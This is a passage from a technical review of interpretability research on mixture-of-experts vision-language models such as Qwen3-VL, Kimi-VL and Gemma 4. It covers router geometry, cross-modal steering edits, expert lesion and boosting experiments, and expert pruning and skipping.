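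If multimodal experts are similar, a label such as "medical" may be accurate but leave out most of what an expert does. ExpertLens could produce such incomplete labels because it uses only the ten highest-scoring words, which come from the dominant direction in the router row. Lasy and colleagues found that explanations built from many features predicted routing better than labels produced by the method of Herbst and colleagues in both models they tested (0.49 against 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b, on a scale where 1 is perfect).

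Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a more basic reason for caution. A router is a matrix, so it can't pull two nearby vectors far apart:

$$\lVert W_r m_i - W_r m_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_r \rVert \,\lVert m_i - m_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router stretches any vector. Similar vectors get similar scores and therefore mostly the same experts. (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version, which concentrates on the directions in which the vectors vary most.) The reverse doesn't hold. Two distant vectors can get the same experts if they differ only in directions that the router ignores.

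Measurements on five language models agreed with this. Passages with similar average vectors used similar experts, and mathematical passages differed from general web text in both their average vectors and the experts they used. On this account, the fact that mathematical text occupies its own region of the stream is enough to explain an apparent mathematics expert. The grouping also need not match human categories. When an MoE model processed different models' solutions to the same competition problem, the solutions shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems.

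### Geometry and the visual clusters

The geometric account also applies to images. Marsili and colleagues found that patches from the same domain have nearby vectors, so by the inequality the router must give them similar scores. Preferences for medical images or related object classes would follow even if nobody had trained the router to recognise either. The overlap between jellyfish and sea slugs could also arise without similar vectors, if the router ignores the directions in which their vectors differ.

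Geometry does not explain why the vectors cluster by domain. They may cluster because of shared meaning or similar appearance, and the vision encoder may have formed the clusters before the language model's first layer. Routing can therefore follow both geometry and meaning, if meaning determines how the vectors are arranged and the router preserves that arrangement. The disagreement is over whether training has fitted the router to meaning beyond what any matrix would do with the same vectors.

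ExpertLens offers some evidence suggesting that training turned the router rows towards directions that carry domain information. Random rows would also send neighbouring patches to the same experts, but there is no reason to expect them to decode to words from one domain. The learned rows often do, even allowing for a lenient judge, and the words match the images that the experts receive. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that trained routers align with the main directions of the data, so the alignment alone doesn't contradict their account.

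An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying object and style independently, for example with photographs and line drawings of dogs and teapots. Researchers would count the experts shared by two images of the same object in different styles, and by two images of different objects in the same style. They would then repeat the count with random router rows as a baseline, which routing maps also need.

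| Which images share more experts | Learned router compared with random rows | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, different style | Clearly stronger effect | Training fitted the router to meaning |
| Same object, different style | Equal effect | The vectors carry meaning, and the router only passes it on |
| Different object, same style | Either | Appearance dominates the routing |

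A small version needs no new images, because Ge and colleagues' materials include 27 concepts both as photographs and as ASCII art rendered as images. However, 27 is a small number, and the models often fail to recognise the art.

Even if a router sorts tokens by meaning, the experts it chooses between could be interchangeable. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts in language models group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing. For images, researchers could test whether the experts differ by running dog patches through the experts chosen for teapots and comparing the outputs with those of the experts the router chose for dogs.

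## Tests for shared representations across image and text

Researchers can swap vectors as well as experts. If the same direction in the residual stream represents "three" at both text and image positions, swapping a vector from text into the image positions should change which digit the model reads in a picture.

### The digit experiment

Xu, Hong and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They gave the model a picture of a digit followed by an unfinished sum in text, such as a picture of "3" and then "+ 2 =". From text-only inputs, they had recorded a vector for the digit in the picture (the source) and one for a different digit (the target). At layer $l$, they changed the image tokens to

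$$\hat{h}_{\text{img}}^{l} = h_{\text{img}}^{l} - \alpha\, h_{\text{src}}^{l} + \alpha\, h_{\text{tgt}}^{l},$$

with $\alpha = 1$. If the target is 7, a successful edit changes the answer from 5 to 9.

The test used 100 such sums, generated at random. The edit succeeded in over 90% of cases in layers 8 to 42 of the model's 48. It worked less often in the early layers, and its success rate fell sharply in the last few.

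Asking for a sum rules out the explanation that the added vector only made the model more likely to output the target digit, because the answer would then be 7. To answer 9, the model has to use the new digit in the calculation.

The equation uses only the difference between the text vectors, $h_{\text{tgt}} - h_{\text{src}}$, so anything common to all text vectors cancels out. The edit can therefore succeed even if image and text vectors lie far apart, as long as the direction from 3 to 7 is the same for both.

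The drop in the last layers is weak evidence about meaning. An edit at an image position can affect the answer only through attention in later layers, and by the last layers the text positions have probably already copied the digit.

Xu and colleagues attribute the low success in early layers to image vectors that have not yet aligned with text, but there are other possible reasons. Krojer and colleagues found that input image tokens resemble text vectors from the middle layers, so a text vector from an early layer may be the wrong one to add. If the 30B model adds encoder features in its first three layers, as the 8B model does, those features would also restore the original digit after an edit there. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) dispute that alignment comes late. They took a model's text vector for a concept such as "Jupiter"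 and optimised an image until its representation at the same layer matched that vector. They found meaningful alignment from the first layer for a variety of concepts.

Even in the middle layers, success doesn't show that image tokens represent the digit in the same direction as text tokens do. If the image's "3" lay in a different direction, subtracting the text vector for 3 would remove nothing useful, but adding the one for 7 could still work because the shared attention weights would process it as they do a 7 in text. Testing the subtraction and addition separately would distinguish these cases. Xu and colleagues describe neither this control nor one with random vectors.

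In a related experiment, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, edited the patch vectors inside Qwen3-VL-2B's vision encoder. Adding a vector for a new object, without subtracting the vector for the old one, made the model name the new object in 72% of tests. When they did both, the edit worked much less often on images that didn't contain the old object (38% on unrelated photographs and 26% on plain grey images) than on images that did. The subtraction therefore seems to act on something in the picture. The digit experiment doesn't show whether its subtraction does the same.

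Printed digits are also an easy case, because they are pictures of text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that spatial relationships and diagrams may align less well. They report success rates for only one model, although they mention that sharing begins in earlier layers in Kimi-VL.

### Shared meaning in dense models

The digit experiment extends earlier work on dense models. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model maps different kinds of input into one space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors. In their tests on 1,000 captioned photographs, LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B represented an image more like its own caption than like an unrelated one. They also gave LLaVA single-colour images. At the best layers, the logit lens returned the name of the colour for just over 20% of patches.

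They then intervened in Chameleon, using pictures with two colours. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the vectors at one colour's patches with the output layer's row for a new colour minus its row for the old one. The edit counted as successful only if the model named both the new colour and the unedited one. If the edit had only biased the output towards the new word, it should have interfered with naming the unedited colour too. At the best layer, the edit succeeded in more than 80% of 48 cases.

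Because this edit replaces the image vectors, it shows that Chameleon can use text directions at image positions, but not that its own image tokens use them. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) reports that Chameleon's image and text vectors are nearly at right angles in every layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* that image and text vectors can lie in separate regions and still share directions. They studied three models that each use the same weights to generate text and images. For each concept, they averaged the vector differences across 100 pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad sentences or happy and sad versions of a picture. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the average vector for happy images was close to the average for sad images and over ten times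 as far from the average for happy sentences. Yet the happy-minus-sad directions from images and from text had a cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with about 0.03 at most for random directions.

These directions also worked across modalities. In the same layers of UniAR, text-derived vectors had 84% of the effect of image-derived vectors when added to image tokens, and image-derived vectors had 74% of the effect of text-derived vectors when added to text. But transfer almost completely failed for left versus right in all three models, and that concept was hard to steer even within one modality. Success with digits or emotions may therefore not extend to the positions of things in a picture.

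Similarity scores alone are much weaker evidence than these edits. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) replaced the image tokens of 13 models with random noise of the same length. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard measures of similarity between image and text vectors could not reliably distinguish the noise from real images. The main cause was the second matrix of the shared FFNs, which pushes all tokens towards the same few directions. Wu, Yu and colleagues' comparison with unrelated captions controls for this effect, because it should affect matching and unrelated pairs alike.

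### Separate circuits for the same task

Nikankin and colleagues found that the attention heads and neurons that mattered for a task differed greatly between the image and text versions of that task, which seems to contradict the semantic hub hypothesis. The overlap was highest at the last position, where the model produces its answer, but it was only 38% even there.

The circuit finding concerns which components the model uses, while the digit and colour experiments test the directions that components write to and read from. For example, one neuron could write the direction for "seven" when the input is an image of a printed 7, and another could write it when the input is the text token. Each neuron would belong to only one of the two circuits, but later layers would receive the same direction from either one.

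The component swaps fit this account. Nikankin and colleagues could swap the image and text components at the question positions and the last position with little loss, so those components seem to work with information in a common format. The components at the picture and list positions, where swapping failed, have to produce that information from different inputs.

Their experiment with moving image vectors from late layers to earlier ones also supports a common format for images and text. Each image token's similarity to its closest match in the corresponding text prompt increased with depth. Moving the later vectors back closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between image and text tasks. The same procedure usually helped less on text prompts, which suggests the gain did not come only from extra processing.

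The findings still conflict on timing. Nikankin and colleagues think image vectors align with text too late for the question positions to make full use of them, but Xu and colleagues' edits already worked at layer 8. The different methods may explain much of this. A similarity score compares whole vectors, while the digit edit requires only the step between two digits to match. Nikankin and colleagues also tested different models and included harder tasks than reading a digit, such as counting objects.

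### What routed experts add to the question

In Qwen3-VL, the digit edit can also change which experts process an image token. If the router reads the edited vector directly, and leaving out normalisation, the score of expert $e$ changes by

$$\Delta s_e = \alpha\, w_e \cdot (h_{\text{tgt}} - h_{\text{src}}).$$

The high success rate shows that such changes in routing, if they occur, rarely make the edit fail. It doesn't show that image and text experts process the digit direction in the same way, because the residual stream carries the edit past the experts by addition, and attention then processes it with weights that image and text tokens share. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL depends little on its routed experts at image positions, so the result may be better evidence about attention than about the experts.

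Two variants would help separate these effects. Researchers could repeat the edit while forcing each image token to use the same experts as before the edit. They could also switch off the routed experts at image positions in the layers after the edit. If over 90% of the edits still succeeded with those experts off, the experts would not be needed to pass on the new digit.

A more direct test of the experts is to add the same digit difference to an image vector and a text vector that are routed to the same dual-use expert. If the expert's output changes similarly for both, the expert processes that difference similarly in images and text. The same test could be run on a vision-exclusive expert, although it would not normally receive the text vector.

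### Evidence from models with fixed assignment

Few tests for shared representations exist for models that assign weights by token type, and there seem to be none for CogVLM. Liang and colleagues plotted separate clusters of image and text vectors, but these came from a model that uses the same weights for both, so they do not show how the vectors relate in Mixture-of-Transformers.

The closest evidence comes from BAGEL, which uses one set of weights for generating images and another for text and for understanding images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether such models use image-related directions when they reason about text alone. They subtracted the average vector for images from the average for text and scaled the result to length one. While the model answered text questions, they removed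 part of each vector $h$ that lay along this direction $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Applying the image-generation direction in layers 21 to 27 with $\alpha = 0.5$ reduced BAGEL's accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 percentage points more than on tasks that need only formal rules. The spatial tasks include following a route described in words. None of 22 random directions matched this effect.

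If BAGEL's two sets of weights shared a direction, that would be evidence against an arbitrary rotation between the vectors for generated images and those for text. But $v$ also contains the text average, which does not change when the image vectors are rotated, so removing that part alone could cause the damage. Repeating the test with a randomly rotated image average would show how much the real one contributes. Janus-Pro, which has a single language model for both tasks, also showed a selective effect, of 8.0 points, so the effect does not require separate weights.

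The direction for image understanding gave a different result, even though BAGEL uses the same weights for those images as for text. Zhang and colleagues could read spatial information from the vectors with a trained classifier, but removing the direction reduced performance broadly instead of mainly on spatial tasks. An edit may therefore fail to isolate information that a classifier can find.

Zeng and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Wang and Li, mainly on BAGEL, in which text vectors steered image generation well but image vectors hardly steered text. This might mean that the two sets of weights use different directions. However, Wang and Li derived both kinds of vector from text inputs and tested text with closed questions, so their study differs from Zeng and colleagues' in more than the model's weights.

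### A test of the rotation argument

The digit experiment can be adapted to test whether CogVLM's image and text vectors differ by a rotation. Researchers would first collect pairs of vectors at one layer: $t_w$ for a word $w$ in text, and $p_w$ for the same word printed in a picture, averaged over its patches. They would then fit the rotation

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\; \sum_w \left\lVert R\,(t_w - \bar{t}\,) - (p_w - \bar{p}\,) \right\rVert^2,$$

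where $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages over all the words. Strictly, this formula also allows reflections, which CogVLM's weights could absorb in the same way. The averages matter because, according to *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026), the main difference between image and text vectors is a shift, which a rotation cannot remove.

The digit edit then becomes

$$\hat{h}_{\text{img}} = h_{\text{img}} + \alpha\, R\,(h_{\text{tgt}} - h_{\text{src}}).$$

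Leaving out $R$ gives Xu and colleagues' original edit, so the two versions are easy to compare.

The rotation should be fitted on words other than the digits, then tested on how well it predicts the digits. Ten digits provide at most nine independent differences, far too few to determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, so a rotation fitted on the digits could match them well simply because they were the data used to fit it.

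Murphy and Brostow showed that a similar procedure can work between models. For each word, they computed the direction in which a small change most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation that maps these directions from text-only Llama-3.1-8B to the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B, and did the same for three other language models. They then tested the rotations on 12 kinds of object left out of the fitting. For a picture with two copies of an object, such as two dogs, they took the direction for a new object minus the direction for the original ("elephant" minus "dog"), rotated it, and added it to one half. Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, while a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs never worked.

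Their directions may also work better for the fit than average vectors. In their comparison on the same 512 words, edits based on these directions succeeded in 80% of cases, compared with 41% for edits based on average patch vectors. More words would help for CogVLM because its width is larger. Murphy and Brostow used 6,000 words to fit rotations between language models.

The test also needs a comparison with vectors from images: the average for pictures of the target digit minus the average for pictures of the source digit. If even that edit fails, the procedure doesn't work in CogVLM and says nothing about rotation. If it succeeds, the other results have the following readings:

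| Text vector without rotation | With fitted rotation | With any linear map | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Image and text directions match, although the design does not require it |
| Fails | Works | Works | They match after a rotation |
| Fails | Fails | Works | They correspond, but not by a rotation alone |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | No linear correspondence, or too little data to find it |

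The third result is plausible because a rotation preserves every angle between vectors. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) gives an example from separately trained encoders in which two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.97 and their images have a similarity of −0.06, so no rotation can map one pair onto the other. CogVLM's image and text vectors may align better, since its visual expert started as a copy of the text weights and trained alongside them.

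CogVLM also lets researchers check the method on a copy of the model whose visual expert weights have been changed to apply a known random rotation to the image vectors. The edit without rotation should fail in this copy. If the fitted rotation worked in the original model, a rotation newly fitted to the copy should work equally well.

Finally, if the visual expert has learned the text model's directions in rotated form, a rotation fitted at layer 10 should also work at layer 20, since a pure change of coordinates has to be the same in every layer. If each layer needs its own rotation, the expert has learned something else.

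## Removing and boosting experts in trained models

Researchers can test whether a trained model needs an expert by removing that expert and measuring how much worse the model's answers become. Ge and colleagues did this for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the three models whose routing they had mapped. They call such a removal a lesion, after the brain injuries that neurologists study to learn which regions a task depends on.

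### How the removals work

Ge and colleagues removed experts in two ways. Re-routing bars a set of experts $R$ before the router chooses, so each token goes to its $k$ best experts outside the set. Zeroing leaves the router's choice $\mathcal{T}_i$ and the weights alone but drops the output of the removed experts:

$$f_i = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{T}_i \setminus R} \alpha_{i,e}\, E_e(m_i).$$

In the toy layer with four experts, the image token used experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Removing expert 1 by re-routing sends the token to experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Removing it by zeroing leaves expert 2's weight at 0.27 and adds no replacement. Re-routing tests whether other experts can do the missing expert's job, while zeroing tests whether the model can work with less expert output.

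Either kind of removal can be applied only at image positions or only at text positions, which is called a scoped lesion. Scoping matters because the same expert may process image patches, question words and answer words. Text positions here include the generated answer and the markers around the image. Removing experts only at the markers changed average accuracy by at most 1.7 points, so the markers explain little of the results below.

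The main tests use the same 600 image-question pairs as the routing map, 120 from each of five benchmarks. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, MMVP uses pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses, V* and ZoomBench test whether a model can see small details, and TextVQA tests reading text in a scene. Ge and colleagues added 100 to 120 questions from each of three harder image benchmarks, and ARC-Easy, a set of science questions without images. They also measured the loss on human-written captions. As a control for removing vision-exclusive experts, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts from each layer.

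With 120 questions, one answer is worth 0.8 percentage points, and a score near 80% has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Comparing the same questions before and after a removal reduces the error, but a change of two or three points on a single benchmark still means little, and averages across benchmarks are more reliable.

### Removing the vision-exclusive experts

Text tokens almost never use Qwen3-VL's 727 vision-exclusive experts. Removing all of them by re-routing lowered the average over the five main benchmarks by 0.7 points. POPE stayed at 92.5%, V* rose from 83.3% to 84.2%, and MMVP fell from 80.0% to 77.5%. The caption loss rose by only 0.011 nats per token. Zeroing the experts instead gave similar results. In Kimi-VL, removing 144 vision-exclusive experts raised the benchmark average by 1.8 points. In Gemma 4, removing 123 lowered it by 1.0 points, and only the 5.8-point drop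 on MMVP was clearly larger than chance.

In Qwen3-VL, removing randomly chosen experts lowered scores more than removing the vision-exclusive set, by 2.4 points on average and about 5 on V* and ZoomBench. The random sets came from the other 5,417 experts, so on average they would take about 13% of text selections, compared with 0.6% for the vision-exclusive set. Much of the extra damage could therefore have occurred at text positions. Removing random sets changed the average score by +0.2 points in Kimi-VL and −1.0 points in Gemma 4.

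If a method finds no damage from removing one set of experts, it should be able to detect damage from removing another. When Ge and colleagues removed Qwen3-VL's 213 text-exclusive experts, the log-odds of the correct answer on a caption task fell from 13.6 to 10.2, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy alone can therefore miss real damage. The nearly unchanged caption loss after removing the vision-exclusive experts is important evidence that they are dispensable, because the loss would register changes too small to alter an answer.

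### Image positions and text positions

In Qwen3-VL, the 16 experts per layer that image tokens use most include 344 vision-exclusive experts and 424 dual-use experts across its layers. Image tokens use the two sets about equally, but removing the vision-exclusive experts lowered the score over all eight image benchmarks by 0.7 points, while removing the dual-use experts lowered it by 31.5. Removing the dual-use experts also reduced the accuracy of full generated answers on TextVQA from 83.3% to 15.6%.

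Most of this damage occurs at text positions. In the scoped lesions, removing the 424 dual-use experts only at image positions lowered the score by 1.0 points, while removing them only at text positions lowered it by 30.0. The removal at text positions also lowered the ARC-Easy score by 22 points, so these experts are needed for language in general. Their heavy use by image tokens explains little of their importance to Qwen3-VL.

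The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over the five main benchmarks. Ge and colleagues removed the vision-exclusive and dual-use experts by re-routing, and removed all routed experts by zeroing.

| Removed experts | Positions | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive | Image | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Vision-exclusive | Text | −1.0 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
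| Dual-use | Image | −1.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Dual-use | Text | −34.8 | −1.3 | −10.2 |
| All routed experts | Image | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All routed experts | Text | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

The large effect of dual-use experts at text positions is specific to Qwen3-VL. Kimi-VL lost only 1.3 points there, and Gemma 4 lost 10.2.

Silencing every expert at text positions lowered scores by 37 to 45 points, which mostly shows that a language model breaks without its experts. Qwen3-VL fell to 50.8% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, and to 26% on ARC-Easy, close to guessing among four options. A text-only model would presumably fail in the same way. The small loss from silencing the experts at image positions is more informative. Qwen3-VL's image tokens then pass through no FFN, yet the model still answered most of the questions correctly.

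Silencing the routed experts at image positions hurt reading text in images more than other tasks. It lowered TextVQA scores by 11.7 points in Qwen3-VL, 16.7 in Kimi-VL and 55.0 in Gemma 4, while the average change on the other four main benchmarks was −0.8, +1.7 and −18.1 points, respectively. Reading therefore accounts for most of the average loss in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. One possible explanation, which the removals don't test, is that experts help turn strokes into something word-like after attention has gathered them from the several patches a word often spans.

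Gemma 4 also lost accuracy on questions that need no reading, even though its dense FFN kept processing the image tokens. Ge and colleagues leave the reason open. Narrow routing alone doesn't explain it, because with its balancing bias switched off, Kimi-VL routes image tokens about as narrowly as Gemma 4 but loses only 3.8 points when the experts at image positions are silenced. In these tests, Gemma 4 also received at most 280 tokens per image, compared with 1,280 for Qwen3-VL and 1,024 for Kimi-VL, so each token may have represented more of the image. Repeating the test at Gemma 4's limit of 1,120 tokens would check this.

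Zeroing may also exaggerate how much Gemma 4 depends on its experts. It removes their average output as well as whatever they compute about a particular patch, and later layers may depend on that average. Replacing each layer's expert output with its average over many images would remove only the information about the patch. If this recovered most of the 25.5 points, it would mean that Gemma 4 depends mainly on the average routed output and very little on what the experts compute about each patch.

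### What redundancy means here

Vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL change image vectors about as much as other experts do, so small outputs do not explain why such an expert could be dispensable. Ge and colleagues compared the length of the experts' output with the length of their input on 2,560 image tokens. The ratio averaged 0.175 for vision-exclusive experts, 0.191 for dual-use experts and 0.164 for all experts. The patch counts for V* also rule out the possibility that vision-exclusive experts receive only blank background.

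An expert's output can be normal in size and still have no effect on the answer. Text positions receive information from image positions only through keys and values, so a change in directions that the key and value matrices ignore never reaches the text positions. A change that does reach them can still have no effect if it repeats information that other patches or layers already supply.

Ge and colleagues call the experts degenerate, a term from biology for different parts that can perform the same function. The re-routing results fit this description. In Qwen3-VL, even re-routing image tokens away from the 32 experts they use most in each layer, which normally receive half of all image selections, lowered its score by only 0.7 points. The zeroing results fit less well, because zeroing every expert at an image position leaves no other expert there to take over. Qwen3-VL seems able to answer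 most of these questions without any routed experts at image positions. Gemma 4 is a better example of experts replacing each other, since it depends on the pool as a whole but not on its vision-exclusive members.

Part of the explanation may be that image tokens stop mattering before the last layer. In *DecoMoE*, Tan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict, for each input, the layer after which a model no longer needs its image tokens. From that layer on, they deleted the image tokens and limited the remaining text tokens to a smaller set of experts. With these changes, Qwen3-VL kept 97.9% of its average performance on six benchmarks. Experts that process image tokens after that layer have little to contribute. This can't explain the whole result, because Ge and colleagues silenced the experts in the early layers too.

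### Boosting mathematics experts

Xu and colleagues instead raised the scores of selected experts to improve a model's reasoning. They started from the observation that Qwen3-VL solved fewer of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 when they rendered the problems as images. The model solved 92.8% as text, 89.0% as images in a printed font, 88.2% in a handwritten font and 87.4% in the handwritten font on a grey grid.

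Misreading seems to cause only some of the extra failures. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the errors on problems that Qwen3-VL solved as text but not as images. GPT-5.2 labeled 68% to 73% of these as reasoning errors, but each style had only 22 to 29 such problems. Telling Qwen3-VL to transcribe the image before solving the problem didn't help; it scored 86.8% to 87.4%.

The researchers suspected routing distraction, in which the router responds to an image by sending computation away from the experts that the reasoning needs. In the middle layers, where image style affected routing most, routing diverged more from that for text in the styles with lower accuracy. This correlation is weak support because it rests on three styles, and accuracy differs by only four problems out of 500 from one style to the next.

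Boosting the experts is a stronger test. Xu and colleagues ran 20 text examples from the relevant subject and compared expert use with that on general chat instructions. They selected experts whose selection frequency was more than 0.3 higher on the subject. In Qwen3-VL, where even use would give each expert a frequency of 0.06, only experts with a strong preference qualify. For each token $i$, they then raised the router score $s_{i,e}$ of every selected expert:

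$$s'_{i,e} = s_{i,e} + \lambda\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the standard deviation of the token's scores across all experts in the layer. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL and to 0.2 for Llama 4 Scout, which uses only one routed expert per token. For example, suppose that $d_i = 1$, an expert scores 1.8 and the last expert to make the top eight scores 2.0. The boost raises the first expert's score to 2.3, so it now processes the token, unless enough other boosted experts have moved above it. An expert already in the top eight keeps its place more easily and receives a larger weight. A token that scores a mathematics expert very low still won't use it.

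As a control, Xu and colleagues gave the same boost to an equal number of random experts in each layer. They also tried forcing the selected experts' scores to the top. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks of mathematics, chemistry and physics problems given as images.

| Model | No change | Random experts boosted | Subject experts boosted | Subject experts forced to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
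| Kimi-VL | 28.65% | 27.84% | 31.01% | 29.38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.24% | 56.25% | 60.72% | 56.42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93% | 47.14% | 49.10% | 44.68% |

The moderate boost improved every model on every benchmark. The largest gain was 3.17 points, or 25 more correct answers out of 788, for Kimi-VL on MathVerse. Some other gains were tiny, such as one more physics problem solved out of 86 for Qwen3-VL. On MATH500 problems rendered in the handwritten font, the boost raised Qwen3-VL's score from 88.20% to 89.42%, closing about a quarter of the gap to its score on text.

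Boosting random experts lowered the average score in all three models, so they are an easy control to beat. Xu and colleagues also tried a harder control, choosing experts using GSM8K's arithmetic problems and testing them on MathVerse, which is mostly about geometry and functions. The gain fell from 1.91 to 0.25 points in Qwen3-VL and from 3.17 to 1.90 in Kimi-VL, while in Llama 4 Scout a gain of 1.02 became a loss of 1.01. The choice of experts therefore matters, although in Kimi-VL the arithmetic experts still gave more than half of the benefit.

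These gains don't show that images had distracted the router. Boosting mathematics experts might help with mathematics in any format, and Xu and colleagues don't report how the boost affects the text versions of the problems. Before the boost, Qwen3-VL already scored higher on the image version of MathVerse (69.29%) than on the text-only version (67.26%), which lacks some of the information in the diagrams. The boost raised the image score further, so at least in this case it did more than bring the image score up to the text score.

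### Whether the two studies conflict

One study suggests that Qwen3-VL barely needs its experts for images, while the other suggests that a better choice of experts improves its answers about images. The experiments differ enough that both findings could be right.

| | Ge and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Remove experts | Raise the scores of experts |
| Positions | Image and text separately | All positions, throughout the answer |
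| Tasks | Mostly short answers about what a picture shows | Problems that need a worked solution |
| How they chose experts | Use by image tokens compared with text tokens | Use on one subject compared with general text |

The boost also applies while the model writes its solution, at text positions, where removing experts did the most damage. The boosted experts are mainly mathematics experts, which hardly overlap with the experts used more for images. The removal results don't suggest that boosting such experts at text positions should fail.

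The studies disagree more on why reasoning suffers. The evidence for routing distraction comes from prompt tokens, so it is mainly a comparison of image tokens with the words they replace. If Qwen3-VL hardly needs experts at image positions, unusual routing there should do little harm. But reading is the one ability for which it does need them, and a mathematics problem shown as an image has to be read. The removal experiments also tested perception much more than reasoning, so they can't rule out that poor routing of image tokens harms a long calculation.

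Boosting experts only at text positions, and then only at image positions, would help to settle this. If boosting at text positions alone gave the full gain, correcting the routing of image tokens would be unnecessary. If most of the gain came from image positions, the finding that silencing experts there reduces performance only slightly would not hold for mathematics.

The image could also disturb routing indirectly, by changing which experts process the words of the solution. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same written solution after the text version and after the image version of a problem, and comparing the routing word by word. Since the words would be identical, any difference in routing would have to come from the format of the problem.

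### Pruning and skipping experts

Engineers also remove experts to save memory or time. Pruning deletes an expert, while skipping keeps it in memory but doesn't run it for certain tokens.

Ge and colleagues compared the effects of removing several sets of experts from Qwen3-VL. Removing the 727 least-used experts did about as little damage as removing the 727 vision-exclusive ones. Removing both sets, 24% of all routed experts, lowered no benchmark score by more than 5 points, while removing a random 24% lowered the V* score by 11.6 points. They also removed the 462 experts with the lowest raw text share, matching the number that Marsili and colleagues had counted as image-leaning, and no benchmark score changed by more than 2 points.

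Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, developed a pruning rule that treats text and image tokens differently. It measures how much the layer's output changes when an expert is missing:

$$\Delta H_e = \mathrm{mean}_i\, \lVert f_i - f_i^{(-e)} \rVert^2,$$

where $f_i^{(-e)}$ is the output after the remaining chosen experts take over most of expert $e$'s weight. Kim computes this separately for text tokens and for the 2% of image tokens that receive the least attention from text. After taking logarithms and standardising the values within each layer, the rule gives each expert the score

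$$(1-a)\, z_e^{\text{text}} - a\, z_e^{\text{low}}$$

and prunes those with the lowest scores. A large effect on text tokens protects an expert, and a large effect on neglected image tokens counts against it. The balance $a$ is 0.8 for InternVL3.5, 0.3 for Qwen3-VL and 0.1 for Gemma 4.

| Model | 25% pruned: image benchmarks | 25% pruned: text benchmarks | 50% pruned: image benchmarks | 50% pruned: text benchmarks |
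|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 98.6% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 97.5% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 97.4% | 92.2% | 89.4% | 79.6% |

The percentages show how much of the original performance remains. Performance fell less on the image benchmarks than on the text benchmarks in every case, even though the rule protects experts that matter to text. The text benchmarks may be more sensitive because they include exam questions that need stored facts.

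Kim also measured how much removing a single expert from InternVL3.5 shifts the output layer's probabilities. In some layers, the shift was up to 29 times larger at image positions than at text positions. The model doesn't use the probabilities at image positions when it answers, so the larger shift may not mean that experts matter most to images. In another test, Kim removed the quarter of experts with the largest effect on neglected image tokens. The probabilities at text positions changed less than after random removal (a divergence of 0.30 compared with 0.48), while those at image positions changed more (1.24 compared with 1.01). As in Qwen3-VL, the removed experts were active at image positions but had a limited effect on the text that the model would write.

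An expert can also look dispensable because the data used to assess it doesn't require it. Pruning half of Qwen3-VL's experts lowered its score on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, from 85.3% to 69.6%. Kim had calculated the experts' importance scores on descriptions of mostly natural images. When 300 of the 1,000 calibration samples were chart examples, the pruned model scored 83.5%. The vision-exclusive experts might also be needed for charts, since none of the five main benchmarks used to test their removal is about charts.

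For skipping, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MoDES*, set separate thresholds for image and text tokens. If $r_{i,e}$ is the router's probability for an expert and $c_l$ measures how much the model's output depends on the experts in layer $l$, the model skips a chosen expert when

$$c_l\, r_{i,e} < \tau_{t_i},$$

where the threshold $\tau_{t_i}$ depends on whether token $i$ is image or text. A search on 1,024 examples finds the pair of thresholds that changes the output least for a given amount of skipping. Qwen3-VL kept 97.33% of its performance with 88% of its expert computations skipped, and Kimi-VL kept 96.25% with 83% skipped.

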